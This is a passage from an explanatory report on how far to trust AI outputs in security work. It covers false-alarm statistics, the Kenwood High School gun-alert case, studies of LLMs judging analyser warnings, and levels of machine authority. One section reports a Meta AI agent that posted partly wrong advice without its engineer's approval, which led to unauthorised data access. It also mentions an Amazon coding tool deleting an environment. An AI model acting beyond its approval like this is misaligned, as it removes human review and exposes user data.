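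Mohsin and colleagues report that CyberAlly reduced false positives from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They describe its misclassifications as rare but give no number, and the drop in false positives doesn't show how many real attacks it missed. Suppose 100 alerts include 30 real attacks and 70 false alarms. A filter that passes on all 30 attacks and 16 false alarms produces a list that is about 35% false alarms. A filter that passes on 20 attacks and 11 false alarms produces a list with about the same percentage, but it hides ten attacks, so only the first filter would justify checking less.

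### Experience and measured accuracy

In both cases, trust grew from experience with the assistant, without a published error rate to support it. Experience is especially useful at the beginning, when people check every answer, but it becomes less informative as they check fewer answers and miss more errors.

Experience is even less reliable when attacks are rare, because an assistant that called every ticket harmless would almost always be right. The wargames avoided this problem by including many attacks. However, CyberAlly had learned from similar exercises, so its record in the wargames may not carry over to an unfamiliar attack on a real company.

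The sample is also small. Even if all 38 of the Companion's all-clears were right, which nobody proved, its long-run error rate on such verdicts could plausibly be as high as 7 or 8%. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts had seen the Companion's reasoning and so can't independently judge its accuracy. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

Interviews can't provide the missing rate either. Analysts can describe the errors they caught and admit to skipping checks, but they can't report an attack they never noticed. Thurner and colleagues warn that analysts may also overstate how carefully they verify a model's output. Interviews are much better for learning why people skip checks, and those reasons could guide an experiment.

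Studies of a single SOC have further limits. Three analysts handled 100 of the Companion's 108 tickets, they chose which alerts to give it, and the people who built it also judged how well it worked. These limits don't make the observations wrong, but the findings may not apply to a bank or hospital, which has different alerts and more to lose. The Companion was also unofficial, so analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues expect that this made the analysts cautious, but don't know whether the caution would last once management approved the tool.

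## Cases where people acted on false alarms or ignored true ones

When a mistaken alert leads to visible harm, an inquiry or lawsuit can establish what each person knew and when. An unusually detailed record exists for a case at a Maryland high school, where an AI system reported that a student holding a bag of Doritos might have a gun. The system monitors camera footage rather than computer networks, but its alerts go through much the same steps as those in a SOC.

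### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, which searches images from existing security cameras for visible guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. Trained safety staff review each alert immediately. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

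On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The table follows the district's timeline, except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' legal complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
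| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Before the three reviewers caught the false alarm, Omnilert's own staff had verified the image and forwarded it within seconds, a company spokesperson said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. According to the complaint, the software's confidence was 90%.

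The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although the software had reported only a possible weapon. Police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him, then found the bag on the floor. In *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Tsui and Sottile quote a local television station, which he told that he had wondered whether he was about to die. His grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that the student was in therapy a month later.

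Accounts differ on how police treated his friends. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four teenagers and searched one. The complaint, filed in November 2026, alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The cause of the alert is disputed. Omnilert said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported.

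### A correct cancellation that went unread

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her the school grounds were clear.

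The students' lawyer says instead that she overrode it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If he is right, her mistake was one of judgement and not, as she says, the result of missing information. The inspector general's account of what she noticed seems to rest largely on what she told investigators. Either way, she had time to phone the central security office, as the district expects administrators to do. Investigators heard that principals had in-person training before the system went live, but they couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance logs.

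Automation bias may have played a part, since the principal passed on a wrong alert. But she looked at the video, and someone who believed the alert was still open might have called the police even without any special trust in software. At Kenwood, three people gave the right answer within two minutes. The harm arose because their answer didn't reach everyone who could act, so more accurate reviewers would not have prevented it. The experiments described earlier would not have exposed this failure, because they tested only individual judgements.

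The officers in the patrol cars could still have stopped the response. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture, which was evidence against the alarm, but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

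Omnilert said shortly afterwards that "the process functioned as intended", and the school superintendent defended the system in similar terms. The review was quick and correct, but the whole process did not work as intended, because its purpose is to send police when there is a gun and not otherwise. In November 2026, the company apologised to the students and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which comes much closer to identifying the fault.

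The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The district agreed to the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Reducing the number of recipients looks like the most dependable of these measures, because a principal who receives only validated alerts can't act on one that the reviewers have rejected. But people inside the school would then learn of a real gun a minute or two later.

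### When one alert in a hundred needs the police

Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to contact the police. The lawsuit describes this as more than 99% "false positives", according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But an alert that needs no response isn't necessarily false. For instance, the software might correctly spot a police officer's own gun.

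The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false alarms a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that is about one false alarm per camera every two years. Each camera would seem very reliable on its own, but guns at schools are so rare that false alarms still outnumber real ones, as expected from Axelsson's argument about base rates.

Responding to an alert can be justified even when few alerts are real. By the threshold formula from the base-rate section, sending police to an unchecked alert with a 1% chance of being real is justified if missing a gunman is at least 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. Many parents would accept that ratio. Omnilert makes the same argument, saying its system sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

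In January 2025, the product also failed to detect a hidden handgun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, and a survivor later sued the company (Landymore, *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*). A more sensitive setting might not have helped, because camera systems can't identify an object that the camera can't see (Maryland Center for School Safety, *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*, 2025). A school that treated the absence of an alert as evidence that nobody was armed would be making the error of omission described earlier.

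None of this justifies the response at Kenwood, because the reviewers had already looked and found no gun. After their review, the probability of a real threat was far below 1%. An armed response is a dangerous way to double-check, since a frightened teenager who runs may be shot. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the students for not running away and said that running "would have been a real problem".

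### Wrong advice from an agent at Meta

A case at Meta, the owner of Facebook, involved an AI agent and a computer system, but no supposed attack. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, which relays reporting by The Information and The Verge, gives this sequence:

1. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question.
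3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong.
5. For almost two hours, engineers without the proper authorisation had access to large amounts of company and user data.

Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level and said that nobody had mishandled user data. A spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, that a disclaimer identified it as a bot, and that the employee knew this. According to Meta, the exposure would not have happened if the person who followed the advice had made other checks.

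That is probably true, but it covers only the last step. The agent had already removed one chance for review by posting without approval, although the engineer might have approved the wrong answer too. The case also shows how little a disclaimer can do. This one identified the source of the advice, which the employee already knew, but not which part was wrong.

Futurism also mentions at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in which the company's AI coding tool made faulty changes and, in one instance, deleted an entire coding environment. The tool changed the system itself in these cases, but the reports again describe no mistaken response to a threat. Neither company's experience confirms what Barnes saw in simulation, where agents cut off uncompromised computers during an attack. Real cases could easily go unreported, because a company that wrongly isolates a server and reconnects it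 an hour later has little reason to announce the mistake.

### Disruption after true findings

Organisations can also suffer when a finding is correct. On 21 October 2026, they rushed to deal with serious vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI systems in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could secure them. The emergency measures affected banks, airlines, government services, Wikipedia and parts of the BBC, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*.

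A visitor who finds a website offline can't tell whether its owner is responding to a real flaw or a false alarm. In this case the flaws were real, and a temporary shutdown was one of the recognised remedies, though some owners may have shut down sites that an attacker could not have exploited.

A string of outages in the following month is harder to interpret. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, several banks and other organisations. *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that warns against heavy-handed AI regulation, attributes problems at banks and the National Security Agency to a rapid succession of patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found. It attributes others to routine malfunctions or problems updating faulty equipment, and identifies no single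 cause. The companies' own explanations also vary. Microsoft's trouble began when a network change exposed a defect in an earlier fix, while JPMorgan Chase's delays were linked to a software bug. Hurried patching may well have caused some of the disruption, but these accounts don't establish that anyone was responding to a false alarm.

### Time, evidence and reversibility

The table compares the school alert, the advice at Meta and the response to the PHP flaws.

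| Case | Was the output right? | What people could and couldn't undo | Time available | Evidence beyond the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | No | Police could release the students, but not undo the fear, and a shooting would have been permanent | 11 minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report | Video, the cancellation and colleagues in the security office |
| Meta | Partly | The company could withdraw the access, but could not have recalled any data that someone had copied | No deadline reported | Other checks, according to Meta |
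| PHP flaws | Yes | Owners could put sites back online, but could not have recalled stolen data | Little, because attackers might exploit the flaws | The published flaws and each organisation's knowledge of its own systems |

Lack of time does not explain the two mistakes well. A possible gunman calls for a fast response, but the principal's report came 13 minutes after the alert, and a call to the security office would have taken perhaps one minute. Nothing in the published account of the Meta incident suggests an emergency. In both cases someone could have found better evidence, and at the school it was already on the principal's phone.

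The PHP response is the one where speed mattered most, and it also had a remedy that was relatively easy to reverse. An owner who takes a website offline for an afternoon loses business and annoys visitors, but can restore the site once someone has checked it. People can't reverse an armed confrontation or a leak of private data in that way, so they have more reason to insist on a check first. (A hospital system or an air-traffic network would be a different matter, because an afternoon offline could itself cost lives.)

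### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. News coverage reports some of the failures but very little about how many such occasions there were. Kenwood is better documented than most cases because the inspector general reported thousands of alerts, but the published findings don't show how often someone acted on a cancelled alert. If another principal had reported a cancelled alert and the school's officer had only looked outside, people outside the school would probably not have heard about the mistake.

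Cases that cause serious harm are therefore more likely to become public. In November 2025, an Omnilert warning brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved students so that crews could search the building, and officers found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. That false alarm might have attracted little notice if it hadn't come so soon after the one at Kenwood.

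The record also lacks details of successes. The school district and the police showed a county councilman examples in which Omnilert had, in his words, "helped prevent bad outcomes", but his statement doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge whether the software prevented harm or only recorded something that staff had already noticed.

Ignored true alerts are even harder to count. A wrongly dismissed alert looks like any other closed ticket until somebody discovers the attack, searches the old records and publishes what they contain. If the attacker gives up or is never discovered, there is no visible harm to investigate. A collection of public cases will therefore include more false alarms that led to a dramatic response than wrongly dismissed alerts, the mistakes that SOC practitioners said they feared most.

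## Tests of checks applied before anyone acts

The principal at Kenwood could have settled the alert with one phone call. Findings about code usually take more work to check, and some checks give much stronger evidence than others. The table shows four checks applied to the claim that a visitor can overflow the memory block in the invented service.

| Check | What it produces | What it can show | What it can't show |
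|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion from a model | Another verdict, such as "vulnerable" | That the claim convinced a second reader | Whether either reader looked at the caller |
| Check of a specific claim against the code | The line where the caller rejects long names, or the discovery that no such line exists | Whether one stated reason is true | Whether the code is unsafe for another reason |
| Reproduced crash or exploit | A 200-byte name that crashes the running service | That the flaw exists in that version and configuration | How serious the flaw is or, if nothing crashes, that the code is safe |
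| Test that fails before the fix and passes after it | The same name, which crashes the old version and not the new one | That the fix stops this input | Whether it stops similar inputs or breaks something else |

This order applies to confirming a finding, since a crash on the running service is much better proof of a flaw than a model's opinion. For dismissing a finding, checking a specific claim is the strongest of the four. For example, a line of code that rejects long names shows why the reported attack can't work, while an attempted attack may fail for some other reason.

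### Second opinions on static-analysis warnings

The easiest check is to ask a model whether another tool's finding is real. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a scanner in which one model looks for vulnerabilities and a different one tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare says it uses two because a single model tends to look at code the same way each time.

Two studies of warnings from static analysers measured both how many false alarms such a filter removes and how many real flaws it loses. Du and colleagues used 433 warnings about Tencent's advertising software. The company's staff had already sorted these warnings into 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) used 58 CodeQL warnings about seven open-source Java projects; 35 of the warnings were false and 23 were real. Its system gives the model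 the path that untrusted data takes through the program and a short set of rules for the type of vulnerability.

The table shows results for Tencent's best method, with four models, and for four of the ten models in *ZeroFalse*. The counts are calculated from rounded rates, so some may be off by one or two.

| Warnings | Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | GPT-4o | 322 of 328 | 26 of 105 |
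| Tencent | Qwen3-Coder | 322 of 328 | 22 of 105 |
| Tencent | DeepSeek-R1 | 311 of 328 | 15 of 105 |
| Tencent | Claude Opus 4 | 309 of 328 | 13 of 105 |
| Java projects | gpt-oss-20b | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 |
| Java projects | GPT-5 | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| Java projects | Grok 4 | 30 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| Java projects | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 35 | 0 of 23 |

At Tencent, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 both filtered alarms with 93% accuracy, but GPT-4o removed 13 more false alarms and lost 13 more real bugs. Reviewing 13 false alarms by hand takes a little over four hours at most, and saving that time would not justify leaving 13 more bugs in the software at almost any company.

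An even worse filter can still look accurate. LineVul, an older detector that Du and colleagues also tried, labelled practically every warning a false alarm. It was right 76% of the time because 76% of the warnings were false alarms, but it dismissed all the real bugs.

Du and colleagues suggest that their method with DeepSeek-R1 could replace at least one round of human review without making the process less reliable. Whether that is true depends on which round it replaces. At Tencent, a developer reads every warning and a second person rereads those the developer dismissed, which makes 761 readings for these 433 warnings. If the model did the first round and a person still read every warning once, people would do 433 readings and could catch the 15 real bugs that the model had dismissed. If the model's dismissals were final, people would read only the 107 warnings it kept and would miss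 those 15 bugs.

GPT-5 kept all 23 real flaws in the Java projects, which is encouraging, but 23 are too few to establish that it never loses one. A filter that loses 12% of real flaws, as Claude Opus 4 did at Tencent, would still keep all 23 about one time in 20. The sample was also unevenly spread across projects. Two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real flaws, and another supplied 11 of the 23 real flaws. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled a warning as real only if it matched a published fix, so a warning about a real flaw that nobody had fixed would count as a false alarm.

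They also tested the filter on 1,974 warnings about small artificial programs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as the best model. On the real projects, it discarded no real flaws but kept 27 of the 35 false alarms. A team that picked its filter from the artificial test alone could have ended up with one that removes few false alarms.

On the Java projects, GPT-5's F1 score for recognising false alarms rose from 0.62 when it saw only the warning and nearby code to 0.955 when it also had the data path and the rules. This supports the earlier argument that a second check gains more from different evidence than from a different brand of model.

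### Whether models check another tool's claims

These filters receive only warnings. An analyser can also give assurances, for instance that a program always checks an index before using it, and these can be wrong too. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models respond to false warnings and false assurances.

They used 916 pairs of vulnerable and corrected C and C++ functions from PrimeVul. Their own analyser wrote notes on each function, listing the risky operations, the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches them, and anything the function fails to guarantee. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies then judged functions under up to six conditions:

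- no notes;
- all the true notes;
- only the true notes about operations that the fix affected;
- only true notes about other operations;
- a false assurance, shown with a vulnerable function, that the missing check exists;
- a false alarm, shown with a corrected function, that a check is missing when it is there.

The false assurances cited a line number, so a model could refute one by reading that line. One assurance in the notes was that line 12 checked a value, but that line only returned an error code. In total, the models made 16,572 judgments, which Liu and Gao call audits.

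Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The effect of false notes depended on their direction. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations, for the four configurations that Liu and Gao tested first.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes | Vulnerable functions found: false assurance | Corrected functions cleared: true notes | Corrected functions cleared: false alarm |
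|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen-Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate by 11 percentage points. V4 Pro's drop was slightly larger but is based on only 29 functions. False alarms did not harm the performance of any of the four models, and they made two of them significantly more likely to clear the corrected function. When told in a note that a check was missing, the models typically looked at the line, found the check and called the note a false positive, but when told that a check was present, they more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. DeepSeek Chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in 28%.

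Liu and Gao then fixed a hypothesis and ran seven models they had not used before. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, compared with true notes. False alarms moved verdicts away from "vulnerable" by 6 points, the opposite of what they claimed. The overall difference was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer vulnerabilities when they saw a false assurance, with losses of 13 to 19 points. No false alarm significantly reduced accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. (No outside body recorded the hypothesis in advance, so readers have to take the researchers' word for the order of events.)

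Kimi K2.6 was an exception, as neither kind of false note influenced it much. It labeled 79% of the functions vulnerable even with true notes, which left little room for false alarms to raise that share.

These results suggest that a model can be too quick to flag code by default and still stop looking for flaws when told that the work has been done. Qwen-Plus wrongly flagged 69% of the corrected functions when its notes were true, which is as bad as the results on PrimeVul pairs described earlier. The same models were good at resisting another tool's false alarms, but several believed its assurances too readily. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial made a similar mistake with false all-clears.

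Han and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because the models they tested often tried to satisfy false warnings. But those warnings ended with an instruction to fix the code, while Liu and Gao asked for a verdict and described the notes as reference material. A model that disputes a false alarm when asked for its opinion may still act on one when told to fix the code.

Liu and Gao's main set tested functions of at most 150 lines, without their callers. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The false notes were also easy to refute, and a mistaken assurance about a distant part of a large program would be harder to catch. Comments and other text around the code can also mislead a model reviewing it.

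### Checking each claim in a separate call

Models may accept false assurances because they don't check them, so Liu and Gao tried four prompt wordings that told models to check, using the same set of 83 functions. The best wording presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and raised DeepSeek Chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Some of the first gain was luck, because Liu and Gao measured it on the same functions they had used to pick the best wording. A security team that adjusts its prompt until it gives the right answers on last month's findings could easily overestimate the prompt in the same way.

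Other approaches helped less. Printing the cited line beside each note didn't help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all the assurances had no effect on the damage done by false ones, and it lowered detection by 10 percentage points when the notes were true, because true assurances had been useful.

The method that worked best checks the analyser's claims and judges the function in separate calls. In the first call, the model receives the function and a list of the claims, and marks each one as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the line that decides it. In the second, it judges the function using the remaining claims and a separate list of the refuted ones. Deleting the refuted claims instead of listing them helped about half as much in development.

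Liu and Gao finalized this method before testing it once on 300 new pairs. For DeepSeek Chat, it raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The model found 23 vulnerabilities it had previously missed and missed 6 it had previously found (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. For Qwen-Plus, detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, with 15 vulnerabilities gained and 7 lost, while detection with true notes fell by 5 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant.

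The 12-point gain for DeepSeek Chat may overstate the method's benefit. On the same functions, the false assurances had lowered the model's score by only about 6 points compared with true notes, so the method did more than undo the damage. This is probably because the researchers always placed the false assurance at the vulnerable operation. Once the first call had refuted it, the second call received a list that pointed to the missing check. A real analyser's mistaken assurance may concern a harmless line, and refuting it would then reveal nothing about the vulnerability.

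When asked in a separate call to check individual claims, DeepSeek Chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that the models had accepted the assurances mainly because they did not check them. The false assurances were still somewhat harder to refute, since the model refuted every false claim about 36 of the 57 vulnerable functions, compared with 48 of the 57 corrected versions.

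In the same test, DeepSeek Chat wrongly refuted 2% of the true assurances but 45% of the analyser's true concerns. Many of those concerns were about harmless operations, so this doesn't mean that it would dismiss 45% of real vulnerabilities. But the model was much too quick to reject warnings, which matters more if the call is used as a filter and a rejection ends the review than if a second call reconsiders the whole function.

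Pipelines like Cloudflare's put most of their checking effort into findings, the kind of claim that Liu and Gao's models examined fairly well. If the first model passes a function as safe, it produces no finding, so the validators never see that function. Cloudflare partly addresses this by changing which model does the searching, because it noticed that different models find different bugs in the same code.

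### What a reproduction proves

Reproducing a flaw replaces argument with a result that other people can repeat. If a 200-byte name sent through the normal sign-up page crashes the service, confident reasoning about the caller cannot rule out the flaw.

But a demonstration proves a vulnerability only if it starts where an attacker would start and has only the access an attacker would have. If an agent writes a small program that calls `store_name` directly with 200 bytes, the program will crash, even though the real caller's check prevents any visitor from causing the overflow. The crash proves that the function lacks a length check, which nobody disputed. curl's maintainers learned this from the OSS Scanner findings, which came with reproducers but were mostly ordinary bugs.

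Even a genuine vulnerability may be much less serious than its finder believes. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares the model's severity ratings with later ones from maintainers and independent scorers. Among 27 findings with entries in the CVE catalogue, 14 ratings differed, and the model's was too high in 13 of those. Only one of the eight findings it rated "critical" kept that rating. For example, Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The 27 findings are a selected group, since each had held up long enough to get a catalogue entry, but they support what curl's record suggested about inflated severity. A demonstration can show that an attack works once the attacker has the credential, but somebody still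 has to judge how likely the attacker is to have it.

The conditions of the demonstration can also make a flaw look worse than it is. In an experiment by Anthropic, models tried to turn 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, five times each. One model, Mythos, succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, but the test ran without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines damage. An exploit in that setting doesn't prove that an attacker could take over an ordinary user's computer.

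The same experiment shows why a failed reproduction is weak evidence of safety. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and less skilled model, succeeded in only 2 of its attempts on the same flaws. A team relying on it would have seen almost every attempt fail and might have concluded that the flaws were harmless crashes.

An attempt to reproduce a flaw can also fail because of how the test machine is configured. The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes a flaw in how Windows handles network traffic that an attacker can exploit only if the target has a security feature called IPSec switched on. A tester with IPSec switched off would see nothing. The flaw is also a race condition, meaning it depends on the order in which two operations happen, so an attack can fail many times on a vulnerable machine before it succeeds.

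A failed attempt to reproduce a finding is more informative if the tester can explain why it failed. If the report is only "We sent a 200-byte name and nothing happened", the name may never have reached the copy. "We sent a 200-byte name and the caller rejected it at this line" nearly settles the question for that route, because it combines the reproduction with a check of a specific claim. Without such an explanation, the accurate label for the finding is "unconfirmed", and a team can reasonably give it low priority without recording the code as safe.

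### A test before and after the fix

In a before-and-after test, the tester runs the same input on the old version, where it should cause the failure, and on the repaired version, where it shouldn't. If both versions pass, the test hasn't shown any flaw, and the repair may be unnecessary. If both fail, either the repair doesn't work or the test is broken.

FixedBench's issues come with tests of this kind, and Jin and Chen's filter used a similar comparison to overturn false alarms. In security work, the test needs an attack as its input, as it did with that filter.

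A test can give the result "failed before, passed after" even when there was no vulnerability. For example, an agent might respond to the false alarm about `store_name` by adding a function called `name_is_too_long` and writing a test that calls it. The test would fail on the old code only because the function doesn't exist there, and it would pass on the new code.

A reviewer can catch this by checking why the test failed on the old code. An error for writing past the end of a block of memory supports the finding, but an error for a missing function doesn't. The check is safer still if someone other than the author of the fix writes the test and uses only parts of the program that existed before the fix. The test must also reach the code the way an attacker would, because the small program that calls `store_name` directly would fail before a needless length check was added and pass afterwards.

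When a flaw is real, the attack test checks only the inputs it contains. If the repaired service rejects only names of exactly 200 bytes, the test will pass, but a 201-byte name will still crash the service. Some of the half-fixed code that agents wrongly left alone in the FixedBench study may have had the same kind of gap. Testing a range of lengths around the limit would expose this mistake. The ordinary test suite should also run on the new version, because the attack test would still pass if the repair made the service reject every name.

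Before-and-after tests are therefore the best of the four checks for judging a repair, but someone has to write the repair first, perhaps for a finding that turns out to be unimportant. A team would sensibly use the checks that take less work to decide which findings deserve a repair, then use a before-and-after test to decide whether to accept it.

### GitHub and Microsoft's MDASH pilot

MDASH, a Microsoft system, runs several of these checks in sequence. According to The Hacker News, it first studies the code to work out what an attacker could reach. "Auditor" agents then flag possible flaws, and "debater" agents try to refute them. The system groups findings that describe the same flaw, and "prover" agents try to demonstrate that the remaining findings are real. MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents, running on several models.

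Microsoft treats disagreement between the models as information, so a finding gains credibility if a debater tries and fails to refute it. How much it should gain depends on whether the debater would have noticed a mistake by the auditor, as the section on base rates explains. The provers add a different kind of evidence, which makes them the more valuable stage when they succeed. But a rule that discards every finding they fail to prove will discard some real vulnerabilities.

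In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft announced that, in a pilot, they had turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, present this as a way to spare maintainers the sorting. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in 20 became a report. Projects received an average of 16.5 reports each, which a small team could plausibly read.

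The reduction helps maintainers, but it doesn't measure how good the checks were. Some of it presumably came from grouping duplicates, which doesn't cause any flaws to be missed. The rest came from rejecting findings, and the value of that depends on how many of the rejected findings were real. Suppose there were 3,000 raw findings, including 150 separate vulnerabilities, and 90 of the 99 reports were correct. The maintainers would see a precision of 91% and be pleased, even though the pipeline had discarded 60 vulnerabilities. If the raw findings had included only 95 vulnerabilities, the pipeline would have discarded five, with the same precision. Judging the pilot requires the losses at each stage, the maintainers' verdicts on the 99 reports and a fresh look at some of the findings that never became reports.

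Anthropic has used people for much of its checking, and they have become the bottleneck. By late May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos found in open-source projects, and judged 1,726 (91%) to be real. Help Net Security relays a warning that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the 91% rate may not apply to the other 21,119.

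Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This avoids having a filter silently discard a real flaw, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, whose workload GitHub and Microsoft were trying to reduce. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Software could have caught many of the duplicates before anyone read them, which would be less risky than letting it decide which findings are real.

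## Assigning decisions and testing reviewers

An organisation can decide how much authority to give software separately for each action, based on how much harm a mistake would do and how fully people could reverse it. If software wrongly marks a vulnerability report as a duplicate, anyone can reopen the report, but wrongly disconnecting a hospital's server may delay treatment, and reconnecting the server doesn't undo the delay.

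### Levels of machine authority

Mohsin and colleagues, who ran the CyberAlly wargames, propose five levels of authority for SOCs, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond collecting logs | Investigate and respond by hand |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server | Approve or reject it |
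| 3 | Removes phishing emails and isolates infected computers | Review the actions periodically and handle unusual cases |
| 4 | Contains attacks, starts recovery and writes the report | Audit the results and set policy |

The examples are sensible, but the formula behind them is not. It sets autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

autonomy = 1 − (*w1* × complexity + *w2* × risk) × (1 − trust)

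If both weights are 0.5 and a task has the highest possible complexity and risk, autonomy equals trust, so a trust score of 0.9 would put the task at level 4. At complete trust, every task gets full autonomy. Trust depends partly on the machine's past performance, which may have been on routine alerts. The formula also has no term for reversibility. A fixed limit on autonomy, regardless of trust, would be safer for actions that people can't undo.

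### An email, a hospital server and a patch

The next table assigns three actions by harm and reversibility. It is an illustration, not a published standard, and each organisation would have to choose its own time limits.

| | Quarantine one email | Isolate a hospital server | Merge a security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | A specific sign of fraud, such as a link to a false login page | Logs, read by an analyst, that show an attacker on that server, and a list of the treatments that depend on it | An attack that crashes the old code but not the new, and a pass on the ordinary tests |
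| Decider | The machine | The head of the incident team, with the senior clinician on duty | A maintainer who neither wrote the patch nor instructed the agent that did |
| Time limit | The machine acts at once, and a person answers any request for release within two hours | 15 minutes, after which a default chosen in advance applies | Three days if attackers are using the flaw, otherwise the next planned release |
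| Way back | Release the email | Reconnect the server by a rehearsed procedure, with paper records in the meantime | Undo the change before release, or publish another version afterwards |

A wrongly quarantined email usually does little harm, but the recipient needs a notice because people can't release an email they don't know about. A machine that is allowed to quarantine emails shouldn't automatically be allowed to clear them as harmless. When it wrongly closes a report of a malicious email, nobody gets a notice, so the mistake may last until the attack succeeds.

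At the hospital, the machine can take narrower steps while people decide, such as blocking the attacker's address or suspending one stolen account. The people in charge may not answer in time, so what happens by default matters. A hospital might choose to disconnect its appointment server if nobody answers, but leave the server that controls drug dispensing connected and phone a deputy. Choosing in advance gives clinicians time to consider what each server does. Whoever cancels an isolation must also reach everyone who could still carry it out, which did not happen at Kenwood High School, where the principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

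A patch is harder to reverse once the project releases it. If the new version of the invented service changes how it stores names, the old version may not be able to read them. A project could therefore let an agent merge patches into a test copy but leave releases to people.

### When a real vulnerability can wait

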